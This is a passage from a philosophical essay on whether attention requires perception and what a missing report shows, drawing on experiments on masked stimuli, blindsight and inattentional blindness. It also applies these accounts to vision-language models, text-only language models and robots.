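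The researchers then told the participants about the rectangles, showed them a slower version, and had them judge on 384 trials whether rectangles were present. Their sensitivity, which measures how well they could tell presence from absence, averaged 0.01, where 0 is guessing. In another experiment, 20 new participants also responded faster when the cue and the coloured disc appeared in the same rectangle, though they could not tell whether this had happened.

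Norman, Heywood and Kentridge (2015), in *Exogenous attention to unseen objects*, found the effect again with stricter tests of whether people could detect the objects. Chou and Yeh (2012), in *Object-based attention occurs regardless of object awareness*, had already found such an effect by showing noise to one eye, much as Jiang and colleagues had.

In *Attention to Unseen Objects*, Mole (2014) argues that it makes no sense to deny that people attended to the hidden rectangles, because the rectangles determined where attention spread. Mole therefore no longer claims that people are conscious of everything they attend to.

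That may concede too much. Norman and colleagues say in a note that they did not try to separate attention to an object from attention to space that spreads within the object's borders. If attention spread this way, the borders determined where it went, but the participants need not have attended to the borders themselves. Wu's condition for attention, that a subject selects something to guide a response, doesn't settle the matter either. The participants selected the coloured disc to guide their response. The rectangle affected how quickly they responded to the disc, but not which button was correct.

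So the result answers only part of Mole's original reply. An unseen object can shape attention, rather than merely benefit from lying in a place people attend to. It remains open whether people attended to the rectangles themselves or only to the regions inside them, but in either case their visual systems registered the edges.

Attention to *features* of unseen stimuli is harder to explain as attention to a place. Kentridge and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment in which Kanai, Tsuchiya and Verstraten hid tilted patterns shown to one eye by showing rapidly changing images to the other. The hidden patterns had an after-effect, which changed the apparent tilt of later patterns. Attending to a feature altered this after-effect, but attending to a place had no detectable effect on it.

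*Attentional sensitization of unconscious visual processing* (Kiefer, Adams and Zovko, 2012) reviews similar findings from masking. A hidden shape sped up responses to a similar visible shape when people were judging shape, but had no effect when they were judging colour. A difference in where people attended does not explain this, because the conditions differed in which feature people had to judge. But people were preparing to judge the shape of a *visible* target, so they may have been ready for shapes in general. That readiness may have increased the hidden shape's effect without their attending to it in particular.

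### Attending to what is not there

A person can be ready for a feature that isn't present. A driver can search a car park for a red car when every car in it is grey, and someone expecting a call can listen for the phone in a silent room. Both are paying close attention, but neither perceives what they are looking or listening for.

Cueing experiments depend on attention of this kind. In the experiment with the hidden rectangles, the cue drew attention to a gap in the grid, and on half the trials the coloured disc then appeared in a different gap. The delay on those trials is part of the evidence that people had been attending to the first gap, where only the gap itself was left to perceive.

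Kiefer and colleagues propose that the brain prepares for a task by making the relevant pathways more sensitive before the stimulus arrives. In one experiment they review, people classified visible numbers, each preceded by a hidden one. A hidden 2 or 3 affected how fast people responded when the visible numbers were 1 and 4, but a hidden 1 or 2 did not when the visible numbers were 3 and 4. The visible numbers had apparently led people to expect a certain range, and this expectation could have been in place even if no hidden number had appeared.

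If searching for red counts as attending to red, and listening for a ring counts as attending to a ring, then (3) is false. A defender of (3) can answer that these people are attending *for* a feature, and that nobody can attend *to* a feature of the scene unless the scene has it. This distinction is reasonable, and it fits Graziano and Webb's definition, in which attending to a stimulus means that its representation wins a competition with others. By that definition, nobody can attend to a stimulus that never arrives, because it produces no representation that could win.

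However, this distinction makes (2) harder to establish. Finding that a system has become more sensitive to F shows that the system is ready to select F, but not that F was in the input or that the system selected it.

It is also not enough for F to be present. Some flowers have ultraviolet markings that people cannot see. A person can attend to exactly the area of a petal that the markings cover and never register them. The mark in the blind spot is a similar case. In both, people direct attention at the right place, but their visual system has no representation of the feature that could benefit from that attention.

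### Too weak to report, or strong and ignored

A person may fail to report a stimulus because it was too weak or because they were attending to something else. In 2006 Dehaene, Naccache and three colleagues used this difference to classify stimuli.

| | Person attends to the stimulus | Person attends elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak stimulus** | Subliminal: it can briefly influence responses, but the person cannot report it | Subliminal: it has little or no influence |
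| **Strong stimulus** | Conscious: the person can report it | Preconscious: the brain processes it extensively, but the person cannot report it until attention turns to it |

The masked discs belong in the top left cell if the observers attended to the discs and not just to their locations. Candidates for the bottom right cell come from experiments on inattentional blindness, in which people absorbed in a task fail to notice something unexpected in plain view. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* reports that such people can still judge features of the thing they missed better than chance, and suggests that they may have been aware of it to some degree. If so, the boundary between preconscious and conscious is less sharp than the classification implies.

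Claim (3) covers only things people attend to, so only the weak, attended stimuli can count against it. The strong but unattended stimuli matter for (2). When a system fails to report a feature, a strong internal representation of that feature does not prove that the system attended to it and withheld a report.

### What is left of claim (3)

If perceiving a feature means experiencing it, the experiments are strong evidence against (3). A defender of (3) can still say in each case that people attended only to a place, or were only ready for a feature. Psychologists use the same differences in speed to show that people attend to things they do see, so a defender who rejects this evidence for hidden stimuli has to explain why it is sufficient for visible ones.

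Another defence is that attention brings awareness once there is enough of it. *The role of attention in eye-movement awareness* attributes a view of this kind to Cohen and colleagues. In the experiment it describes, however, people's reported awareness varied while measured attention did not vary with it. That is weak evidence against the view, since the measure may have missed the attention that mattered. The view is also hard to test because nobody has said how much attention is enough, and it would no longer cover everything that attends, only what attends enough.

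If perception can be unconscious, (3) is in a better position. None of the experiments refutes it, provided that attending to F requires F to be present and the system to register it. The strongest version that survives is therefore:

**(3′) If F is present in a system's input, and the system registers F and gives it priority in guiding what it does, then the system perceives F, perhaps without experiencing it.**

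Absent cars and ultraviolet markings do not satisfy this condition. Nor does the flickering disc in the blind field of the five patients, because nothing the patients did depended on it. The hidden rectangles may not satisfy it either, since the region inside them may have had priority rather than the rectangles themselves. The masked discs probably do, because the arrow gave the colour of one disc more influence than the colour of the other. If they do, (3′) implies that the observers perceived the colours of discs whose presence they could not detect. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to say what perception requires beyond registering a feature and giving it priority.

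## What it takes to perceive something

Whether the observers themselves perceived the colours of the masked discs depends on what perception is, and the main philosophical accounts differ on that. They also differ on which machines could perceive anything.

### Seeing a thing and seeing that something is so

The philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished seeing a thing from seeing that something is so. A child who has never heard of armadillos can see one, but to see *that* it is an armadillo, the child would also have to recognise it as one. Seeing the thing requires no belief about it, and philosophers call this simple or non-epistemic seeing.

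*Dretske on non-epistemic seeing* identifies two claims in Dretske's idea. The first is that people can see things for which they have no concept. The second, which the paper disputes, is that people see every object that stands out visually in front of them, including those they do not notice. If Dretske is right about the second claim, failing to report an object is very weak evidence of not having seen it.

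Someone who counts the legs of a five-legged dog and says "four" may well have seen all five legs. They attended to the number of legs but failed to see *that* there were five, so claim (3) is false if perceiving a feature means seeing that the thing has it. Claim (3) is easier to defend if perceiving a feature only means seeing the thing that has it, but then claim (5) is much weaker than it appears.

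For Dretske, seeing normally involves experience. *Perceptual Experience and Perceptual Knowledge* quotes his remark that people with blindsight get information about objects "without experiencing (seeing) the objects". In 2006, however, he proposed a test for object perception that does not require experience. According to the lecture notes *A Test for Perception?*, the perceiver must have information about the object, the information must be available to control and guide action, and it must have come through "accredited receptor systems", such as the eyes. When ragweed pollen makes people with hay fever sneeze, their bodies have information about the pollen, but the last two conditions rule this out as perception. Dretske admitted that the test had "too many loose ends" to survive philosophical scrutiny.

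By this test, a person perceives a feature they attend to and do not report if they could use the information. That can be hard to judge. In a 1994 experiment, people saw a word such as "table" between two numbers, then completed the stem "tab" under instructions either to use the word they had seen or to avoid it. People who were aware of the word could follow either instruction, but those who registered it without awareness were more likely to write "table" even when they were trying to avoid it. Dretske proposed that awareness is missing when information is not available to a person as a reason for acting, and these people fit that description. But it is not obvious that the word "guides" people who are trying to avoid it.

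### Measuring light and perceiving a surface

In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Tyler Burge defines perception as "objective sensory representation by the individual". For Burge, a representation is a state that can be accurate or inaccurate, and whose accuracy helps to explain something. He contrasts this with merely registering information. In a lecture translated by Barcellos (*Tradução do original “Origins of Perception”*, 2026), he gives the examples of plants responding to light, single-celled paramecia responding to chemicals, and water pumps responding to the level of a liquid. Biologists can explain what the plant does without calling its state accurate.

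Being accurate is also different from being useful. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Origins of Objectivity* gives Burge's example of an animal whose predator detector goes off too often. The false alarms misrepresent the world, but they could help the animal survive if each one made it stronger and more agile.

An *objective* representation is about things in the environment and not about the stimulation of the senses. The difficulty is that the same stimulation can have many causes. The light L that reaches the eye from a matt surface depends on the light that falls on the surface, I, and the proportion that it reflects, R:

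L = I × R.

A white sheet that reflects 90% of 100 units of light sends out 90 units, and so does a black sheet that reflects 3% of 3,000 units. The two sheets can't be distinguished by the amount of light they send out, but people can usually see that the one in the shade is white and the one in the sun is black, which psychologists call lightness constancy. In *Burge’s Defense of Perceptual Content*, Ganson, Bronner and Kerr describe one rule that the visual system may use, which is to treat the surface that sends out the most light as white and judge the others by comparison. The rule can produce illusions, because the brightest surface in view may be grey.

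Burge describes constancies as capacities to represent things "as the same, despite radically different proximal stimulations". Proximal stimulation is what reaches the senses. Size constancy lets people see that a car stays the same size as it drives away, and shape constancy lets them see that a tilted plate is round. Burge considers constancies "certainly sufficient" for perceptual representation and conjectures that they are also necessary.

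Constancies do not guarantee that the *individual* perceives. *Consciousness and Criterion* notes that Burge thinks some objective representations belong only to a subsystem, such as part of the visual system. The clearest sign that a representation belongs to the individual is that it can guide the whole animal's actions, such as eating, fleeing or looking for a mate. A person therefore perceives an attended but unreported feature if they represent it objectively and the representation can guide their actions.

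Burge does not require consciousness for perception. He points out that jumping spiders have perceptual constancies, although nobody knows whether they are conscious. This supports his view less than it seems to, since not knowing whether spiders are conscious is no evidence that they perceive without consciousness.

Ganson and colleagues doubt that constancies mark the boundary of perception. People judge distance partly from small differences between the images in their two eyes. The mechanism behind these judgments has to overcome ambiguous stimulation, as Burge requires, but it is not a constancy mechanism. Burge replies that distance has a constancy of its own, because a red circle and a blue square can look equally far away. Ganson and colleagues answer that such a constancy has no use in psychological explanations. They also note that human smell has no constancies, so on Burge's account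 people register odours without perceiving them. This conclusion is hard to accept, which suggests that constancy is good evidence of perception but not a requirement.

### A format of its own

Ned Block agrees with Burge that perception can be unconscious, but distinguishes it from thought by its format. On his view, perceptual representations contain no concepts and work like photographs, in which parts of the picture stand for parts of the scene. A picture of a five-legged dog shows the legs without stating how many there are, unlike the sentence "The dog has five legs." In *Perception, Qualities, and Concepts*, Berger and Rosenthal count Block among those who think perception has its own type of content. They defend a rival view on which perception also involves concepts.

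Reporting a feature doesn't affect the format in which someone represents it. If they attend to the feature and represent it in the perceptual format, they perceive it, provided that the representation is theirs and not just a subsystem's.

The format of a transformer's representations is hard to identify. Each vector in a vision encoder stands for a patch of the picture, so the vectors keep some of the picture's layout, but they can also encode categories. A probe that recovers the number of legs does not show whether the model represents that number as a picture would or as a sentence would.

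Block also treats aftereffects as a sign of perceptual representation. Looking at a female face, for example, can make an ambiguous face look more male. A model that processes each picture separately cannot have aftereffects of this kind, but it also lacks the adaptation that produces them in people, so their absence is weak evidence about the format of its representations.

### Perceiving as a way of being conscious

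G. E. Moore held that perceiving is a way of being conscious, just as being red is a way of being coloured. On this view, unconscious perception makes no more sense than a red thing without a colour. Many philosophers who now hold it are relationalists. They think a perceiver is in direct conscious contact with objects, with no representation in between. Naomi Eilan defends a relational view against Burge in *Perceptual Objectivity and Consciousness*. All these philosophers would say that a person perceives an attended, unreported feature only if they experience it, and they could experience it without reporting it.

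Phillips (2018), in *Unconscious Perception Reconsidered*, argues that some psychologists have defined this view away without refuting it. For example, Stephen Palmer's textbook defines visual perception as acquiring knowledge about objects and events from light. Palmer explained that he left experience out of the definition because vision without awareness is logically possible, but Moore denies exactly that.

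Phillips also compares perception to gold. Chemists discovered that gold is made of the element Au, but a single atom of Au is not golden. One could say that Au makes up gold only when there is enough of it to look and behave like gold. Similarly, the process that psychologists study might make up perception only when it is conscious. Psychologists could then find that process occurring unconsciously without finding unconscious perception.

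The comparison shows that the view is consistent with the science, but not that it is true. Chemists readily call a single atom gold. But most people would deny that someone had perceived a thing they were not aware of, according to the psychologist Martha Farah, whom Phillips cites. However, *Do we have Unconscious Perception?* quotes several researchers who call unconscious cases perception without hesitation.

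### Phillips and Block on unconscious cases

Phillips argues that even if Burge's definition is correct, no experiment has shown that perception can be unconscious, though he does not claim to have shown that all perception is conscious. His argument depends on the requirement that perception be the individual's own, which Burge and Block both accept. Phillips holds that the best evidence that a representation belongs to an individual is that it is available to guide what they do, and that without this evidence there is no positive reason to attribute it to them. If someone could use a feature they attended to but did not report, he would accept that they perceived it, but would suspect that they were conscious of it.

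This creates a dilemma for anyone who believes in unconscious perception. If people can tell a stimulus apart from others, they may be faintly conscious of it but too cautious to say so. If they can't, the evidence that they registered it is indirect, and the representation may belong to their visual system rather than to them.

An experiment by Norman, Akins and Kentridge (2014) illustrates the second half of the dilemma. They masked a coloured disc with a coloured ring, and people identified the ring's colour as fast as they could. The lighting changed between the disc and the ring, so the ring could match the disc in surface colour or in the wavelengths of light it sent to the eye, but not in both. People responded about 25 milliseconds faster when the surface colours matched, even when they could not detect the disc. Their visual systems had therefore shown colour constancy, by correcting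 for the lighting, for a disc they did not see.

Phillips accepts that the visual system represented the disc's colour objectively, but not that the people perceived it. The disc may simply have prepared the visual system to process the same colour again. He compares this to an unseen stimulus that makes a person's pupils widen. The wider pupils may help the person see what comes next, but that does not mean the person perceived the stimulus. The same reply applies to the discs and rectangles that Kentridge and Norman hid in their earlier experiments. Phillips therefore considers (3′) too weak, because a feature can have priority in a system's processing without being available to the individual.

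It is also not enough for a stimulus to affect someone's answers. Snodgrass, Shevrin and colleagues showed people one of four words for a millisecond and asked which it was, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. People who preferred to look hard for the word scored about 28% when they did so. When the same people had to say the first word that came to mind, they scored 22% to 23%, slightly below chance, although they were still trying to name the right word. The word was affecting their answers, but they were not using it. Phillips could say the same of the people who wrote "table" against instructions.

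Blindsight illustrates the first half of the dilemma, since patients can answer questions about the stimulus. But it may fail Burge's test of objectivity. Phillips reports that in 2007 Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz found that a patient, DB, matched coloured stimuli purely by wavelength. A person with colour constancy allows for the lighting, so a red cup looks red both in daylight and under a yellowish lamp. DB apparently responded to the light itself and not to the colour of the surface. Phillips also cites studies in which GY and another patient, MS, detected only sharp edges and sudden changes in brightness. Burge based his claim that blindsight involves constancies on an early book by Weiskrantz, but in 2002 Weiskrantz wrote that he knew of no blindsight study that had tested any of them.

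A defender of Burge can reply that the finding about DB concerns only colour. People who see no colours can still perceive shapes, and a patient without colour constancy might have another constancy. If constancies are not necessary for perception, as Ganson and colleagues argue, DB might perceive without any constancies. The result still shows that accurate guesses in a blind field are not enough for perception in Burge's sense.

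Block finds blindsight less convincing than experiments on healthy people, because brain damage makes the results hard to interpret. In *Debate on Unconscious Perception* (Phillips and Block 2016), he relies mainly on an experiment in which hidden erotic pictures affected people's attention. Heterosexual men's attention usually moved away from pictures of nude men, but heterosexual women's and gay men's did not. Block concludes that the people themselves perceived the pictures, because sexual preferences belong to a person and not to a visual system.

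Phillips replies that the effect of a representation matters more than its subject. Erotic pictures also change people's pupil size in ways that depend on their preferences, but people do not decide to widen their pupils. Block answers that the pupil's response is not a simple reflex, since attention and imagination can affect it. Phillips's argument is stronger. An automatic shift of attention may be like a blush, which can reflect what someone cares about without being something they do.

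Block also complains, more generally, that Phillips needs a different objection for each kind of experiment. Bruno Breitmeyer has listed 24 methods for hiding stimuli, and it would be odd if all of them failed for different reasons. Phillips points out that Breitmeyer lists ways to suppress *reports*. By Phillips's count, Block himself thinks seven or eight of the methods leave the experience intact.

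Reaching and grasping pose a more serious problem for Phillips. *Does perceiving require perceptual experience?* describes how Block turned to them in 2017. Some people with brain damage cannot judge the width of a disc, either in words or by holding a finger and thumb apart. But when they reach for the disc, they open their hand by the right amount, which requires allowing for the disc's distance. So they have size constancy, and it guides their movement.

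Phillips suggests that the patient chooses to pick up the disc while an automatic system adjusts the grip. In experiments, such a system can redirect people's hands against their intentions. But a skilled typist also leaves individual keystrokes to an automatic process, and the typist is still typing. Likewise, a representation that shapes the patient's grip seems to guide something the patient does. Phillips also answers that the patient may be conscious of the width after all. With both answers available, hardly any result could count as unconscious perception. That would be reasonable if there were independent evidence that everything an individual perceives is conscious, but Phillips says he has not argued for this directly.

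### From a light meter to a robot

If we leave experience aside, the accounts suggest three conditions for perception that can be applied to any system: information from outside can guide what the system does, the system has perceptual constancies, and there is an individual that does the perceiving.

| System | Guidance | Constancy | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light meter | Guides only its user | None | None |
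| Blindsight patient | Guides guesses and pointing | Not for colour in DB; otherwise little tested | The patient |
| Image classifier | Determines a label | Possible, but easy to mistake for indifference | Doubtful |
| Vision-language model | Affects answers to many questions | Some models answer constancy questions well | Disputed |
| Text-only language model | Affects the text it produces | Unclear what would count | Disputed |
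| Robot | Guides movement | Useful for grasping, if the robot has it | The whole robot, perhaps |

A light meter pointed at a surface measures luminance (L) but cannot separate illumination (I) from reflectance (R). It registers light as a water pump registers the level of a liquid, and none of the accounts gives a reason to say that it perceives.

The blindsight patient passes Dretske's 2006 test because information from the eyes guides the patient's pointing. According to Block, the patient perceives the stimulus if the representations of it are in the right format. Phillips and Moore's followers would say that the patient perceives it only if they have some experience of it, which they may.

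An image classifier may correctly label a photograph "cat" whether the light is bright or dim. But constancy involves representing an attribute as the same despite changes in conditions, so a classifier that made no use of colour would lack colour constancy even if it gave the same label under any lamp. *Advancing Perception in Artificial Intelligence through Principles of Cognitive Science* (2023) concluded that constancy in the AI systems of that time depended largely on what their training data contained. A classifier also does nothing with its label, so guiding the system hardly differs from producing its output.

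A vision-language model can use the same information in different ways depending on the question, which brings it closer to what Dretske and Phillips require. The fifth leg in the pictures by Vo and colleagues is a difficult case because a probe could find it in the vision encoder, but the model answered "four". For Phillips, that would resemble the hidden disc, whose colour the visual system represented but the person could not use. If no question or task could get the model to use the information about the leg, there would be no reason to say that the model perceived the leg, rather than that its encoder registered it.

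A text-only language model can also use a feature flexibly. It might use the language of a passage to choose the language of its reply, or to answer a question about the author. The word "sensory" is hard to apply to the model, since it has nothing like an eye or an ear.

The robot is the best candidate for perceiving among the machines. It needs information about the size and distance of cups to pick them up, and its movements involve the whole machine. Ganson and colleagues note that the theories of vision on which Burge relies have roots in machine vision, where researchers wanted robots to build accurate representations of their surroundings. Phillips cites psychologists who compare the automatic system for grasping to a semi-autonomous robot, and uses the comparison to argue that the system's representations are not the person's. The comparison doesn't show that a robot cannot perceive,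 because a robot may not be part of a larger individual as the grasping system is part of a person. On Moore's view, the robot would still need to have experiences.

### A test of 155 models

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested whether 155 models could judge an object's colour, size or shape correctly when the lighting, distance or viewing angle changed. Most of the test items were photographs and videos, but 25 came from classic psychology experiments and five were AI-generated pictures of geometric shapes. The items add up to 253, though the paper's abstract gives 236.

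| Constancy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Shape | 72.3% |
| Colour | 58.8% |
| Size | 58.4% |

Accuracy ranged from below 20% in some small models to above 90% in GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. On average, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size, but size explained only 28% of the variation.

Sun and colleagues leave open whether good scores reflect *functional* constancy, in which a model allows for changes in conditions, or *correlational* constancy, in which it relies on patterns in its training data. For example, a model might work out the shape of a tilted plate from the angle of the photograph, or it might answer "round" because plates usually are. The second possibility is a realistic worry, because Vo and colleagues found that models answer from memory even when the picture shows something else. A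 better test would use pictures that go against the usual pattern, such as an oval plate at an angle that makes its outline circular. The classic experiments pose another problem, because they and their correct answers may have been in the models' training data.

A model could also reach the right answer by reasoning. It might note that a wall looks grey and the room is dark, and infer that the wall is white. People can do this too, but the constancies that interest Burge come from automatic processes within the perceptual system, and Block would classify the inference as thought. The answer alone does not show which process produced it.

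A wrong answer does not rule out constancy either, since the language model might fail to use what the vision encoder represents. To find out, researchers could vary the surface colour and the lighting separately, as Norman, Akins and Kentridge did with people. The researchers could then look for a representation inside the model that changes with the surface colour but not with the lighting, and check whether altering it changes the answer. Sun and colleagues recommend studying the models' layers, but their own experiments examined only the answers.

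### Whether tokens are perceived or merely received

A language model starts with the same vector for the token "cat" whoever typed it and whatever font they used. A human reader has to recognise letters in varying light, from different angles and in different handwriting, which requires perceptual constancy. The model doesn't need constancy for this because its input already consists of exact symbols.

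This suggests that a language model receives tokens without perceiving them. The closest thing to a token in human vision is probably the pattern of light on the retina. In *Shape, Perspective, & What Is and Is Not Perceived*, Burge and Burge (2022) report wide agreement that people perceive objects and their properties, not the images that objects cast. A language model could likewise perceive something through its tokens without perceiving the tokens.

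One candidate for constancy is the language of a passage, since a model might represent very different sequences of French tokens as French. But not all stability of this kind is constancy. People continue to see a surface as the same shade when its shape changes, and Ganson and colleagues point out that psychologists do not count this as lightness constancy. Lightness constancy solves the problem of separating lighting from reflectance, which are mixed together in L. A long French passage poses no similar problem, because its words normally determine what language it is in.

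The writer is a more promising candidate for something a model could perceive. A child or an adult could have written the same sentence, sincerely or as a joke, and a model might distinguish these cases using the context. It would then represent something outside its input from ambiguous evidence. But when someone realises from a letter that its writer is angry, most people would say that the reader saw the words and *inferred* the anger.

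Existing accounts do little to settle whether text could serve as a sense. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) notes that Burge starts from sensory systems that already have the right connections to their environment, but whether a stream of tokens provides such a connection is the point in dispute. Dretske's test has the same gap, since it does not explain what would make a tokeniser an "accredited" receptor. The safest claim is that language models register features of text and use them. Calling that perception requires a broader definition than the one that covers seeing and hearing.

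### A head, a network or a character

If a language model perceives, it is not obvious what does the perceiving. An attention head is as poor a candidate for perceiving as for attending. The psychologists Klotz and Neumann, whom Phillips quotes, say that people and animals perceive, but stages of processing and areas of the brain do not. For example, the reflex centre that controls sneezing does not perceive what sets off the sneeze.

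The whole network is a more plausible perceiver because it produces the answer. The philosopher Gareth Evans held that information belongs to a person, not just to part of their brain, when it feeds into a system that thinks, applies concepts and reasons. If anything in a language model thinks and reasons this way, it is the whole network. But a company may run the same network in thousands of conversations at once, and information from one conversation is not normally available in the others. If the network were a single perceiver, it would perceive passages in all of these conversations but normally be unable to compare a passage in one with a passage in another. It makes more sense to treat the network's processing of each conversation as a separate perceiver.

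Users, however, seem to be talking to a character, usually an assistant with a name and a consistent manner. Kant thought that a person must be able to attach "I think" to each of their representations, and the assistant is the one that says "I". But the same network can write for other characters. If a user asks it to play a detective who knows no French and then shows the detective a letter in French, the network has to register the letter's language to write a convincing reply, such as "I can't read a word of this." The detective also says "I", but is fictional and perceives nothing.

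An assistant is more stable than a detective invented for one conversation, and its answers usually draw more directly on what the network has registered, but it still isn't a separate perceiver. Whether the perceiver is the assistant or the network at work on the conversation affects how strongly a failure to report a feature counts as evidence that it wasn't perceived. If the assistant were the perceiver, its sincere denial that a passage was in French would be good evidence that it hadn't perceived the language. The denial is weaker evidence if the perceiver is the network, which may have used the passage's language in writing that denial.

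## What a missing or delayed report shows

Claim (4), that a missing report does not count against perceiving, is true when nobody has asked the person, but not when someone says there is no piano in a well-lit room. The hard cases are people who say no when asked. How strongly their "no" counts against perceiving depends on how readily they would have said yes, which psychologists have been able to measure since the 1950s.

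### Sensitivity and caution

Signal detection theory assumes that perception is noisy. When an observer looks for a faint light, the visual system responds a little even if there is no light. A light makes the response stronger on average, but some responses without a light are stronger than some responses with one. The observer says yes when the response exceeds a level called the criterion, which people can move. A doctor who fears missing a tumour will call more scans suspicious than one who fears needless operations, even if both are equally good at telling which scans show tumours.

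Suppose an observer says yes on 30% of trials with a light (the hit rate, H) and on 5% of trials without one (the false alarm rate, F). Two formulas separate how well the observer detects the light from how cautious they are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Here z(0.30) is −0.52 and z(0.05) is −1.64, so the sensitivity, d′, is 1.12. A d′ of 0 would mean that the observer could not detect the light at all. The criterion, c, is 1.08. A c of 0 would mean no preference for either answer, and positive numbers mean a preference for "no".

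Now suppose the light always appears on either the left or the right, and the observer has to say which. They can choose the side with the stronger response, so they don't need a criterion. The theory predicts that they will be right on a proportion Φ(d′/√2) of trials, where Φ is the inverse of z. For this observer that is 79%, although they deny seeing 70% of the lights.

The table shows what happens if the observer's sensitivity stays the same and only the criterion changes. The last column assumes that half of the trials contain a light.

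| Criterion (c) | "Yes" with a light | "Yes" without one | Correct side, when choosing | Chance that there was a light, after a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 29% | 79% | 29% |
| 1.08 | 30% | 5% | 79% | 42% |
| 2 | 7% | 0.5% | 79% | 48% |

A "no" from the most cautious observer hardly changes the odds that there was a light, so it can't be good evidence that the observer didn't register one. Claim (4) should therefore be a matter of degree. Not reporting F counts against perceiving F only to the extent that the system would have been likely to report F if it had perceived it.

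The theory's formulas are the same whether a response just below the criterion comes with a faint experience or with none, so the theory does not settle what the observer experienced. Phillips and Block discuss this as the "problem of the criterion", which cast doubt on much of the early research on unconscious perception.

### Whether blindsight is caution

Phillips (2021), in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, applies this reasoning to blindsight, the best-known evidence for perception without experience. He argues that blindsight patients have conscious vision that is very poor and unlike normal sight, and that they are too cautious to call it seeing.

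The patient GY answers cautiously. Azzopardi and Cowey measured his criterion at about 2 when he had to say whether a stimulus was present, and at about 0 when he had to choose which of two intervals contained it. For moving stimuli, his sensitivity in the two tasks matched, as expected if both rely on the same signal.

The wording of the question also affects what people report. Stoerig and Barth flashed bright spots in GY's blind field and told him to press a button when he *saw* something. He rarely did, except for spots near the centre of his gaze, where some of the visual cortex had survived. When they told him to press it when he was *aware* of something, he responded to the same spots over large parts of the blind field. In a 1997 experiment, GY knew where black discs would flash and picked the right interval on 98% of trials at one location and 97% at another. He reported awareness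 on 65% and 62% of the trials at those locations, and said he was "seeing a lot".

Phillips's account also explains a result that looks like unconscious perception. Persaud and Cowey asked GY to name the part of his blind field where a pattern had *not* appeared. When the pattern had high contrast, he wrongly chose its actual location 62% of the time, almost as often as when they asked him where it was (64%). Phillips suggests that GY chose the location with the stronger signal unless he was sure he had seen the pattern, which he rarely was. The people who completed "tab" as "table" against instructions may have done something similar.

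Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, reply that caution cannot explain everything. Their best evidence comes from an experiment by Persaud and colleagues, who showed GY weaker stimuli on his sighted side so that he did equally well on both sides. He reported awareness on 43% of trials on the sighted side and 3% on the blind side. He was just as willing to bet money on his answers for the blind side, so he was not generally more cautious about that side. But his bets there corresponded less closely to whether his answers were right.

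Phillips points out that equal performance does not imply similar experiences. A colour-blind driver can read a traffic light from the lamp's position and do as well as anyone else. If vision in the blind field is strange enough, GY might apply a stricter standard there before saying he is aware of something. Michel and Lau answer that people find it hard to keep separate criteria for different places, and that GY's awareness also varied *within* his blind field when only the contrast, speed or location of the stimulus changed.

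They also question the assumption that the criterion concerns only what people are willing to say. The brain might have a *perceptual* criterion, a level of activity below which there is no experience to report. Neurons that respond to elephants sometimes fire when there is no elephant, without making people see a faint one. On this account, damage to GY's visual cortex left many signals below the perceptual criterion but still strong enough to guide a forced choice. Researchers have shifted the measured criterion of mice by altering activity in the visual cortex, without much effect on sensitivity. The mice could not have adjusted their willingness to respond, because the changes came unpredictably from trial to trial.

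A person's answers alone cannot show which kind of criterion has moved. Phillips prefers the simpler theory, with one conscious signal and one criterion, and notes that a change of wording should affect what people say, not what they see. That is a good argument about the bright spots. But Michel and Lau suggest that GY might have learned to tell from bodily effects, such as his eye movements, that *something* had appeared. He could then be aware that there was a stimulus without being conscious of the features he was judging.

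Static stimuli are harder for both sides. GY was more sensitive to them in forced choices than in yes-or-no questions, even after the usual correction by √2. Azzopardi and Cowey suggested that his criterion for static stimuli might drift from trial to trial, which would make his sensitivity in the yes-or-no task look lower than it was. Michel and Lau accept that explanation but ask why his criterion was steady for motion, which he sometimes reported experiencing. They think that an experience gives a patient something to anchor the criterion to. Phillips could answer that GY had more practice with motion in his blind field, though according to Michel and Lau there is no evidence that he had. (Phillips also warns that the √2 rule does not always hold, even in people with normal sight, so the 79% in the example is a prediction and not a certainty.)

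Phillips has the stronger argument about the evidence, because GY's "no" is a poor guide to whether he experienced anything. But Phillips has not shown that GY experienced the features he judged correctly, and the gap between 43% and 3% is hard to explain as caution. This dispute matters less for claim (4). Both sides agree that GY had information about stimuli he denied seeing, so his denials hardly count against *unconscious* perception. They disagree about how much the denials count against conscious perception.

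Peters and Lau tested healthy people without asking whether they saw anything. They showed them two masked patterns in a row, only one of which contained a target, and had them judge the tilt of both and bet on one of the judgments. Anyone who could judge the target's tilt without being conscious of it should have bet at random, but people who could judge the tilt could also bet sensibly. Phillips discusses the study in *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis* and argues that researchers should assume perception is conscious until they have evidence to the contrary. The result fits that assumption, but sensible betting shows only that people had some access to how good their evidence was, and such access may not always be conscious.

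### Missing what is in plain view

Inattentional blindness looks like a clearer case of not perceiving, because the stimulus is strong and the people have normal sight. In the most famous example, about half of the people counting basketball passes in a video do not report noticing a person in a gorilla suit. Makaela Nartker and three colleagues, including Phillips, suspected that some of these people had noticed but were cautious about saying so. They might doubt that what they saw was "unusual", or worry that noticing it would suggest they had neglected their task.

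Testing this takes many people, because each person can be surprised by the same thing only once. The five experiments in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* had more than 25,000 participants, each contributing one critical trial. In the first experiment, people saw a cross for 200 milliseconds and judged which of its arms was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line also appeared near the left or right edge of the display. Of the 374 people analyzed, 107 said they had noticed nothing unusual. The researchers then told them about the line and asked which side it had been on, and 63.6% answered correctly.

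The other experiments varied the stimulus and the questions. The table gives the sensitivity of people who said they had noticed nothing.

| Experiment | Unexpected stimulus | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red line, 200 ms | Side: 0.51 |
| 2 | Red or blue line, 200 ms | Colour: 0.38 |
| 3 | Red line, 200 ms | Side: 0.34 (only people "highly confident" that they noticed nothing) |
| 4 | Black or white shape moving for 5 seconds | Colour: 0.82; shape: 0.21; side: 0.07 |
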